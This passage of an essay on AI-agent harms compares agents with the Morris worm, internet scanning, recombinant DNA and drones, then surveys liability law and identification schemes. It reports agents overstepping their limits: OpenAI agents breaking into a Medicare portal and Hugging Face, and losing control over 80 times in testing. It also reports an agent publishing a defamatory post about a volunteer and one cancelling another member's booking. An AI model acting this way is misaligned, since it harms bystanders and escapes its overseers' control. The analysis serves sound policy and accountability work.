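Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected, and he contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. By Seeley's chronology, they sent it about six and a half hours after the first trace of the worm, and it took almost two days to arrive because administrators fighting the worm had shut down a gateway on the message's route. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

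Morris had also made the worm difficult to read and released it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT needed until midday on 4 November to finish taking it apart, in part to learn what else it might do. Morris already knew, and a call under his own name on the first night would have saved them much of that work. OpenAI made a milder version of this mistake when it withheld what it knew about the Medicare break-in.

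Nobody knows exactly how much harm the worm did. GAO (1989), the US Congress's auditing office, traced the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers to a guess that 10% of MIT's machines were affected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. He estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million, but the true total must be above the lower figure, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500. Most of the losses were staff time, and agents have likewise harmed volunteers mainly by taking up their time. The worm did no lasting damage, although experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files.

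GAO also found that people who discovered the worm did not know whom to tell, because nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from news of the repairs. According to the National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*, an informal network of users dealt with the worm.

Two officials at DARPA, the American defence research agency that had started the network, spent those days passing fixes between universities. One of them, William Scherlis, later told Communications of the ACM that the worm was the point "when scale overtook trust". The two officials proposed a permanent team. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), the agreement to set it up at Carnegie Mellon University came on 14 November, twelve days after the worm's release. In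 December, DARPA (1988) announced it as the Computer Emergency Response Team, which would put affected users in touch with experts and keep a list of contacts at each site. Communications of the ACM later counted 313 such teams in 68 countries. Scherlis thinks having many is better, since nobody would trust a single team enough.

The first response team was quick to set up because it needed no new law and had no power to punish anyone. People harmed by agents could benefit from a similar team. Shambaugh had to use his blog to appeal to the agent's unknown operator, and the hosts that OpenAI's agents visited had no obvious place to ask whose agents they were. Existing response teams could handle the break-ins, but an insulting blog post and 300 unwanted emails are not security incidents, so someone else would have to take those complaints.

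### What the court decided

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

The Act made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. In 1991 the Second Circuit rejected this argument, mainly by comparing two versions of the law. Congress had put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" before the access only. The judges admitted that some remarks in the committee reports supported Morris's reading, but upheld the conviction.

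Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were all on the internet. The judges answered that he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account.

The ruling meant that someone who deliberately sent a program into other people's computers could be guilty even if he had tried to avoid damaging them. It does not cover an operator whose agent breaks in unexpectedly, though some other law might. Morris meant the worm to get into those computers, whereas Andrew did not ask his agent to cancel another member's booking, and as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI asked for a way into the Medicare portal. The judges also quoted a 1986 Senate report, which explained that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

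The Internet Activities Board, the committee that guided the internet's technical development, asked for more than the criminal law did. Its policy statement *Ethics and the Internet* (1989), published two months after the worm, lists five kinds of conduct as unethical when done "purposely", including gaining unauthorised access and wasting people's time. A separate passage on experiments that affect the whole internet calls even negligence "irresponsible and unacceptable". This is close to a norm against careless release. The statement set no penalty and listed no precautions, so researchers who wanted to comply had to work out what care required.

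### Scanning the whole internet

Cerf (1991) gave the first detailed answer in *Guidelines for Internet Measurement Activities*. He asked researchers to test their methods thoroughly beforehand, publish their plans where administrators could easily find them, and warn the response team if their work might look like an attack. If a measurement would put an undue burden on someone's computer, the researcher needed that person's explicit permission.

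By 2013 researchers wanted to contact nearly every computer on the internet. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *ZMap*, introduced a program that could send a tiny message to every public address in under 45 minutes from a single ordinary machine. A scan like this can show how many computers still have a known flaw. In one, they found 3.4 million devices that an attacker could have taken over. But the scanners could not ask billions of owners for permission in advance, and the owners had no standard way to signal that they did not want to be scanned. The researchers therefore recommended seven practices:

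- Work closely with the administrators of your own network, who will receive some of the complaints.
- Check that the scan will not overwhelm that network or the company that connects it to the internet.
- Show that the scans are harmless, on a web page and in the public records of the addresses they come from.
- Explain the purpose and scope of the scans in every communication.
- Give people a simple way to opt out, and act on their requests promptly.
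- Scan no more widely or often than the research needs.
- Spread the traffic over time or over several sending addresses, where feasible.

The researchers followed these practices for about a year and 200 scans. They received emails from 145 recipients, most of them polite requests to be left out or warnings that the university might have an infected computer. They excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who held 0.11% of public addresses. Fifteen replies threatened lawsuits or attacks, and in two cases somebody did attack. Since there are about 3.4 billion public addresses, the researchers received roughly one reply for every five billion messages they sent.

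An opt-out is a good rule for scanning because the first contact places almost no burden on the recipient. The message is 40 bytes long, and most people never learn that it arrived. When an agent emails a stranger, the first email is the main burden, and an opt-out prevents only later ones. Most of the other scanning practices carry over well. The operator of an email agent could write a short page explaining who runs it, what it is for and how to make it stop, and could test the agent on friends before it writes to anybody else.

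Durumeric and colleagues revisited the etiquette in 2024 and added that researchers should first check whether somebody has already collected the data, and should run new code against their own systems to see how it will look to an administrator. They also learned to verify opt-out requests, and to let opt-outs expire after a year or two because addresses change hands. They do not want anyone to treat these practices as requirements, since a researcher tracking a criminal group, for example, may have good reason to scan without giving a name.

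The etiquette has little influence on most people who scan. In early 2024 ZMap accounted for about 35% of the traffic from internet-wide scans of the most common type, and none of the 100 networks that sent the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. ZMap used to put the same number in every message, which let administrators recognise and filter its traffic but did not identify the person scanning. Some users removed the number from their own versions. In early 2024 the developers stopped including it by default, although their tests had found that it made no significant difference to how many computers answered.

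### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter calling for a pause in such work until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

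Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and compulsory showers, and ruled out some experiments for the time being, such as copying genes for toxins. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and to test that weakness rigorously first. The rules were to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they became the model for the US National Institutes of Health guidelines, though people still argue about the meeting's wider significance.

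Matching precautions to risk would work for agents too. An agent that only reads public pages might need only a log of its actions, while one that writes to strangers would need approval for each first message. A model with its safety filters turned off would belong on a sealed network. The advice to test weak bacteria before relying on them also applies to alignment training, which AISI had relied on to protect outsiders.

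### Drones

A small drone can hurt people or hit an aircraft, and its pilot may be out of sight half a mile away. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration began requiring hobbyists to register drones of more than 250 grams, which costs five dollars, and mark them with a registration number. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. Because somebody watching from the ground can't use that number to identify a drone in flight, most registered drones must now also broadcast an identifier, their position, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The agency began enforcing the broadcast rule in March 2024.

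Anyone nearby can receive the broadcast with a suitable phone app, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name in the register. A bystander can therefore report a particular drone without learning who owns it. Shambaugh needed this kind of arrangement, and agent identifiers could work similarly. The weight threshold is also useful because it exempts people who fly toys. For agents, the equivalent threshold might be whether the agent can write to people other than its operator.

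### How the four compare with agents

| | The worm | Internet scans | Recombinant DNA | Drones | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can release it | A skilled programmer | Anyone who can run a command | A trained biologist with a laboratory | Anyone who buys one | Anyone who can install free software |
| Can the release be undone? | Only by cleaning every computer | The scanner can stop, and there is little to undo | Probably not, if an organism spreads | The pilot can land it, but injuries remain | The operator can stop it, but cannot unsend its emails |
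| Who can be traced | Nobody at first, since Morris hid the origin | Researchers who identify themselves | The laboratory, through its employer and funder | Registered owners, by the authorities | Often nobody, unless a host or model provider helps |
| Who bears the harm | Staff at other sites | Network administrators, slightly | Laboratory workers first, then the public | People below and in aircraft | Hosts and bystanders |
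| Who enforces the rules | The courts | Almost nobody, though networks can block scans | Funders and universities | The aviation authority and police | Mostly hosts |

Of these technologies, the Morris worm caused harm most like the harm an autonomous agent could cause, since it imposed hours of work on people who had nothing to do with it. But the worm was more predictable than an agent. It followed fixed rules, and once programmers had its code, they could list everything it would and would not do. Morris could have found his mistake by testing. Testing an agent is also worthwhile, but ten good trials do not show what it will do when a stranger refuses its request. Agents are easier to stop, however. The worm ran on other people's computers, while an agent usually runs on its operator's machine or a rented server, so one person can switch it off.

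**Scanning**, like running an agent, is something anyone with the software can do to people they will never meet. But every message in a scan is the same, so a researcher can work out the effect of a billion from the effect of one. An agent writes a different message to each person, so its operator cannot judge later messages from the first. A researcher running a scan also knows exactly which addresses it has contacted, whereas Sage and Jacobs learned only afterwards what their agents had done.

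Recombinant DNA research is the best example of people slowing down before anything had gone wrong. The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money. The researchers and their colleagues were also the people most at risk, which gave them a personal reason to be careful. None of this applies to the thousands of people who run OpenClaw at home. The biologists also wanted to keep their organisms inside the laboratory, whereas many agents would lose most of their value if they were cut off from the outside world.

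**Drones** are the best precedent for tracing ordinary owners. But a police officer can go to where a drone is, whereas an agent can act on a site in one country for an operator in another, and can open a new account whenever a host closes the old one. Drone rules also rely on manufacturers to build an identifying broadcast into the hardware, which most buyers would find hard to remove, but OpenClaw's users can change any line of its code. The nearest equivalents to drone manufacturers are the companies that supply the models and the hosts that supply the accounts. An operator can avoid the model companies by running a model at home, but avoiding the hosts is harder because an agent needs somewhere to act.

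## Who is legally answerable for an agent

If agents had a register like the one for drones, people harmed by an agent could report it and the authorities could find its owner. The victims would still need a law that made the owner responsible. Governments have written few laws about agents, so most claims will rely on older laws on computer crime, negligence and defective products. Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

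### Blaming the agent

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability (whether a reasonable person could have expected such harm) and comparative fault (how much of the blame belongs to others).

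Suppose the band that lost a paid job in the street-party example sues the organiser in California. AB 316 forbids her to argue in her defence that the agent edited the directory on its own initiative. She can still argue that the client had already chosen another band, that nobody would expect an agent looking for musicians to edit a website, or that the volunteers should not have let a new account change entries. The argument about what people expect comes close to the forbidden one, but it concerns what she could have known, so the band can answer it with evidence that agents often do such things.

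The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had successfully used the argument that AB 316 removed. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for a trip to his grandmother's funeral. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him $812.02. Business groups feared that courts might read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and senators amended it to clarify which defences and evidence defendants could still use. One supporter acknowledged that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

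Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* reads the law as covering everyone from the model's developer to the business that uses the finished product. Andrew lives in Australia, but a private operator like him in California would also have "used" AI. The commentary adds that defendants who can't blame the AI will need records of their testing and monitoring, which is another reason to keep activity logs.

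No court appears to have ruled on AB 316 yet. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law and cites AB 316 to preempt the defence that the agents did it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

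The case could fail before a judge reaches AB 316. Hugging Face decided not to sue, and LASST does not believe an agent has ever hacked LASST itself, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Its claimed loss is that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

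### Computer crime and intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems the obvious law to apply when an agent breaks into a website. Morris's conviction under it required proof that he intended the access, but often no person intends an agent's break-in. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports law firms' view that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a human causes an intrusion.

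The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an agent very differently "at least for now". A court could close this gap by attributing the agent's apparent purpose to the company that ran it. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to recognise intent in anything that isn't human.

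Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case against the company or individual behind an agent would probably fail, since they "would have to be at least reckless". By this he means building or prompting the system despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. Many criminal codes define recklessness more loosely, as knowingly ignoring a substantial risk. By that definition, an operator who saw an agent break into one site and released it again unchanged might be reckless. Recklessness still wouldn't be enough for the main federal hacking offences, which require intentional access.

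The outcome may also differ for agents that use a customer's account. On 5 August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its federal computer-crime claim against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly entered customers' private Amazon accounts while acting for those customers. The ruling is little help to a laboratory whose agent entered a server on nobody's behalf, and it doesn't decide whether a host can enforce its own rules in other ways.

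Les Leopold, writing for Common Dreams, wants prosecutors to test the federal law in court now. If it proves inadequate, he wants legislators to change it so that companies and the people who run them can't escape liability by delegating illegal acts to a machine. He thinks one serious prosecution could change the industry almost overnight.

Prosecuting an executive under present law would probably fail for the reason Calo gives, but there is a precedent for a law that doesn't require intent. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found signs of rodents in a food warehouse. Under the food law, prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. His fine was $250. It would be much harder to justify imprisoning someone who had taken reasonable care, and executives who feared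 prison would have a strong reason not to search old logs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare break-in.

### Ten minutes a day

Victims have a better chance with negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, because a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone intended harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury and resulted in damages.

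Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). A person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L. He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours. Most of the operators in these cases similarly failed to have somebody watching their agents.

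Suppose an agent writes a blog and its operator could spend ten minutes a day reading posts before they go up. Over a 30-day month, that is five hours, worth $300 at $60 an hour. If there is a 1% chance each month of a defamatory post that does $50,000 of harm, the expected harm is $500 a month. That is more than the $300 of review time, so the operator has a duty to review the posts.

Someone who reads the agent's posts every day will miss some bad ones. If reading catches nine out of ten, it prevents $450 of expected harm a month, which is still more than the $300 it costs. Reading breaks even when the chance of a defamatory post is about one in 150 a month (300 ÷ 45,000). Below that, an operator could reasonably skip the daily reading.

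An operator below the threshold may still have a duty to take a cheaper precaution. If the software holds for review only the posts that discuss a named person, reading them might take ten minutes a month and cost $10. That precaution is worth taking unless the chance of a defamatory post is below one in 4,500. The calculation also changes after something has gone wrong, because a repeat is then more likely.

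Nobody knows the real probability for a given agent, and juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done without doing this arithmetic. The formula is still useful because it counts a stranger's loss at full value, whereas an operator deciding alone tends to count only the $300.

Defendants will often argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected courts to struggle with foreseeability because autonomous systems can behave unpredictably. But a plaintiff doesn't have to show that the operator could predict the exact act. Someone who lets a dog loose in a playground can foresee that it might bite a child without knowing which one. Calo expects the defence to weaken with time. The first company in court can point to the lack of precedent, but he says that proving foreseeability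 "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Plaintiffs also don't always need to know what happened inside the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, who gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that alone. The comparison fits an agent that logs in to a server with stolen credentials better than one that writes a rude blog post, since people disagree about when rudeness becomes wrongful.

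### Paying for harm without fault

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The classic cases involve activities that remain dangerous even with good precautions, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because developers themselves say safeguards are imperfect. He would let a victim collect from either a model's user or the company hosting it, and judges would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

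Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally concerns physical injury and property damage, and most of what agents have done so far is neither. Calo thinks that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. So negligence is the likely rule unless legislators choose otherwise.

The blog example shows what would change. All the figures are dollars per month.

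| | Operator reads nothing | Operator reads every post |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | 0 | 300 |
| Expected harm to others | 500 | 50 |
| Operator's expected cost under negligence | 500 | 300 |
| Operator's expected cost under strict liability | 500 | 350 |

An operator who expects to pay would read the posts under either rule. The remaining $50 falls on the victims under negligence and on the operator under strict liability, which affects who runs an agent at all. If the blog is worth $320 a month to the operator, they would keep running it under negligence but stop under strict liability. Stopping is the better outcome, since the blog costs everyone together $350. Weil argued more generally in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that developing advanced AI puts risks on third parties who have no dealings with the company, and that liability can make the company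 bear them.

Large companies can cope with strict liability better than individuals. A laboratory that expects ten $50,000 incidents a year can budget $500,000 or insure itself, while a careful hobbyist might never cause any harm but could lose his savings if he did. Strict liability would also spare victims from hiring experts to show that a laboratory's methods were careless, a point that large companies can afford to dispute for years. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, who thinks that state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers and that AI's norms are too new for existing injury law. Weil replies that a federal ban on state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum.

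The two rules also affect what companies try to find out. Under negligence, a company that studies its model's dangers produces documents that a plaintiff can use to show it knew about them. Strict liability removes this reason not to look, because the company is liable regardless of what it knew. But it also makes each reported incident more expensive for the company, so it would work better alongside a legal duty to tell the people affected.

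Neither rule does much if victims can't find the operator. If only one victim in four finds him, an operator who reads nothing expects to pay $125 a month (a quarter of $500), which is less than the $300 cost of reading. The rules also do little when the operator has little money. Someone with $5,000 in savings can't pay $50,000, so the expected cost to him of a 1% risk is at most $50. Both problems mostly concern private operators, and a tougher rule wouldn't solve either. Making the model's provider pay, as Porcaro's proposal might, would solve them in some cases. It would also give the provider a reason to know its customers, who would lose some privacy.

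### The European Union's new product rules

American courts already apply strict liability to some defective products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a product can be defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain. Courts still disagree about when software counts as a product.

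The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and makes a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can, in some cases, presume that a defect existed. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules.

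The directive would help few of the people in the cases so far. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work, but not for damaged reputations or lost time. It also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover the OpenClaw project, but it would cover a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw. An operator who only runs an agent isn't its manufacturer.

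In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped victims prove fault in cases involving AI. A claim against a careless operator in Europe therefore depends on each country's ordinary law.

### What governments owe one another

An agent can harm people in a country whose courts have little power over its operator. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that governments have some responsibility for such harm, because international law "arguably" requires a state to exercise due diligence when it allows people to develop and deploy agents on its territory. This duty would cover harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad, whether the agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

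This is a duty of conduct, so a government could meet it by making reasonable efforts to prevent harm, even if those efforts failed. After the Medicare break-in, Australia could have argued that the United States had let a company test dangerous agents with too little supervision. The United States might have answered that it could not have expected this in June. That answer is weaker now that dozens of incidents are known. The White House has since organised an agreement with AI companies on responsible development, but it is not binding, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

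The duty's status remains uncertain, and no court or treaty body has clearly applied it to AI agents. Just Security also notes that state responsibility usually concerns foreseeable harm, that no central body enforces international law, and that the United Nations Security Council is often deadlocked. The United States has a veto there. An injured country can retaliate with sanctions, but few would do so over a statistics website. A bystander can't bring such a claim and must rely on a government to do it.

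### An anonymous hobbyist

MJ Rathbun's operator almost certainly committed no computer crime by letting the agent attack Shambaugh, because the agent used only public pages and its own accounts. Shambaugh's most plausible claim would be defamation. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about him and was at least negligent about whether it was true. Calling him a hypocrite is probably an opinion, but the invented details the post presented as fact might qualify as false statements of fact. If the operator's account is true, publishing the posts unread looks clearly negligent. If California law applied, AB 316 would rule out the excuse that the agent wrote them.

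Shambaugh would have a weaker case if a court considered him a public figure, even if only in disputes about open-source software. He would then have to prove that the operator knew the statements were false or seriously doubted them. An operator who had never read the post could hardly have done either. Defamation law for public figures thus gives inattentive operators some protection, and AB 316 doesn't change that, because this defence concerns the operator's state of mind.

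He would still have to identify a defendant. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order companies such as GitHub to hand over their information about an account. Courts in several states require some evidence for the claim first, to protect anonymous speech. GitHub might then supply only an email address that doesn't identify the owner. If this cost $20,000 in legal fees, which American plaintiffs usually pay themselves even when they win, few people would try it against a hobbyist who might have no money.

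Shambaugh probably couldn't collect from anyone else either. A 1996 federal law generally protects hosts like GitHub from claims over what their users post. He could argue that OpenClaw's default settings were careless, but he would have to show that they caused this attack, which may be hard because the operator had told the agent to answer people without asking first. The model's provider might be a better target, but nobody has identified it. So Shambaugh may well have a valid claim but no remedy.

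### A laboratory

OpenAI was easy to identify after its agent entered the Medicare portal, and it could pay any likely award. It was both the developer and the operator, so it couldn't shift much blame to a customer. Other laboratories may be able to shift more of the blame. Meta attributes one of its incidents to Irregular, an outside company whose configuration error gave a Meta model internet access during a test. Under AB 316, a defendant can use that kind of evidence to reduce its share of the damages. According to a British commentary on Mondaq, liability will probably fall on some combination of developer, tester and host.

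A negligence claim over the portal would have a fairly strong argument for carelessness, because OpenAI's logs already recorded similar attempts on other websites, and negligence law considers what a defendant should have known as well as what it knew. California's attorney general makes much the same argument about the Hugging Face attack in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

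Services Australia could struggle to recover its losses in negligence. These seem to be mainly staff time and the cost of repairing its website, and courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses couldn't recover the income they had lost when residents moved away. Services Australia might do better by arguing that the agent interfered with its server, since the agent left files there. Patients whose only harm was worry about their records would probably recover nothing.

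People with smaller losses are worse off still. In 2003 the same court ruled that Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, had not wrongfully interfered with the company's computers. The emails neither damaged the computers nor impaired their working, and the time staff spent reading them didn't count. Rob Pike would face the same obstacle if he sued Sage, and losing a minute would not be worth a lawsuit anyway.

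A public authority can sue when the harm to each victim is too small to justify a lawsuit. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance (interfering with something the public shares). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Florida's attorney general has asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and cites the Australian break-in among his reasons (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

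Such cases could make a laboratory more careful, but they don't necessarily compensate the people affected. Any civil penalties that California wins would go to public funds in the state, and Services Australia would still have to pay for its own repairs.

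## Proposed codes and identification schemes

Courts act only after an agent has harmed somebody, and usually only if the victim can find its operator. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have proposed rules that would apply earlier. Many of these proposals depend on agents identifying themselves, but a website that can recognise agents can also block them, so an agent that identifies itself may get less done than one that doesn't.

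### Identifiers, monitors and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* when agents still struggled with simple tasks, but they expected them to improve. They wanted society to have "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, where, why and how. Tests before release can't provide this information, because people connect models to new tools afterwards.

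"Visibility into AI Agents" assesses three ways to make the use of AI agents more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might reveal only that an agent is involved, or also which one. Watermarks can mark pictures or text as AI-made, but identifiers would also cover an agent's actions, such as buying a plane ticket.

Most of the work would fall to the company that runs an agent for its users. That company can generally see everything the agent produces, while an airline's website receives only the booking. For large numbers of agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggested relying on the companies that supply the computers. They did not call for immediate adoption of the measures, partly because they worried about privacy and the concentration of power in a few companies.

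A log of what a personal assistant does also records its owner's messages, purchases and appointments. A company can protect its users by not storing what they type, but the log may then lack its most useful part. In the MJ Rathbun case, the dispute is about what the operator told the agent, and a record of the agent's posts alone can't settle it.

Identifiers can concentrate power too. If websites accepted them only from a handful of companies, those companies would in effect decide who may run an agent. An agent running on a free model on someone's home computer might be blocked from most sites.

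Private operators could protect their privacy by keeping the log on their own computers until somebody complains. An operator could edit the log before sharing it, but software can make this detectable. Every evening, the software could compute a fingerprint of the day's log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single word, and send only the fingerprint to an outside service, without revealing the log's contents. If Rathbun's operator had done this, Shambaugh could have checked whether the messages the operator published matched the original log. The method doesn't catch someone who feeds the software false records from the start, but few operators would plan that far ahead. OpenClaw's own daily log doesn't offer the same protection, because the agent can rewrite it.

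### Signed requests

Websites used to rely mostly on honesty to identify automated visitors. A browser sends each site a line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the software. A site can also post a file called robots.txt that tells automated visitors where they may go. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scrapers, which copy web pages in bulk, respected this file and still do. But anyone can ignore the file or send a false string.

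Digital signatures are harder to fake. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, long numbers that work only together, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign a few facts about the request, such as the site's address and the signature's expiry time. The site uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor who copies the signature can't use it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, has also proposed a way to recognise agents that identify themselves properly.

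A valid signature shows only that the request came from someone with the key, not who gave the agent its goal, what the goal was, or whether the agent behaves well. If a company signs requests for a million users and one of them sends an agent to harass a volunteer, the volunteer can learn from the signature only which company to contact.

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could make a key in seconds. Hosts would not learn the operator's name, but they could recognize an agent they had already warned. Because the operator could make a new key after a ban, a host would have to treat each new key like a new account, with tight limits until it has a good record.

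An agent can also carry proof of what its user has allowed. Pattison and colleagues point to proposals that extend OAuth, a standard that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password. A gym member could give an agent a credential that only allows it to book classes in the member's name until the end of the month. If Andrew's agent had carried one, the gym's software could have refused its request to cancel somebody else's place, even though nobody had foreseen that it would try.

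### A right to act through an agent

Most codes put duties on the people who build or run agents. Pattison and colleagues would also put duties on websites. They think websites too often treat an agent working for a customer like a malicious bot, and that many secretly block or slow down agents. Developers respond by disguising their agents, and both sides waste effort on the contest. The paper proposes three principles to end it.

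The first, delegation, is that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The agent needs no permission of its own, because it only exercises the user's. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, and whom others cannot ignore without overriding the patient. The agent has to stay within what the user authorised and obey every limit that applies to the user.

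Under the second principle, transparency, agents should identify themselves and the person they act for, and websites should disclose which agents they block and why. Where a person could visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

The third principle is that websites should restrict agents only as much as a concrete risk requires. A restriction must serve its stated aim, be the mildest measure that works, and not do more harm than good. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, other people's privacy and the protection of spaces meant for humans, such as support groups, as possible grounds. They reject vague fears and the wish to keep out competitors. They also doubt that a website may block agents to protect its advertising income, because the law lets people use ad blockers.

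No authority enforces these principles now. Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that promises open access but secretly blocks agents. They don't think it could create a general right to use agents, which would take legislation. They describe their proposals as close to a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June 2026.

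The delegation principle fits the gym case well, since Andrew had no right to cancel another member's booking and so neither did his agent. It fits the street-party case badly because it permits each of the 300 emails, given that the organiser may write to any musician she likes. The emails also don't pass through a website that could set a proportionate limit, though her email provider perhaps could. Pattison and colleagues focus mainly on the balance of power between users and large platforms, and mention bystanders mostly as a reason for a platform to restrict agents. They do accept that Wikipedia acted properly in blocking TomWikiAssist, since its volunteers could not review hundreds of such agents.

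Pattison and colleagues are less convincing on another objection, which is that a website may forbid its customers to share an account with a friend, so it should also be able to forbid sharing one with an agent. They reply that the friend would otherwise have to pay, while an agent gains nothing for itself and would never have become a customer. But the company behind the agent does gain, since it charges for the agent, learns what people buy, and could steer them towards sellers that pay it. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data on the side as a breach of the agent's duty to its user, and would let websites block agents that do it, but websites can rarely see whether it is happening.

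### Amazon against Perplexity

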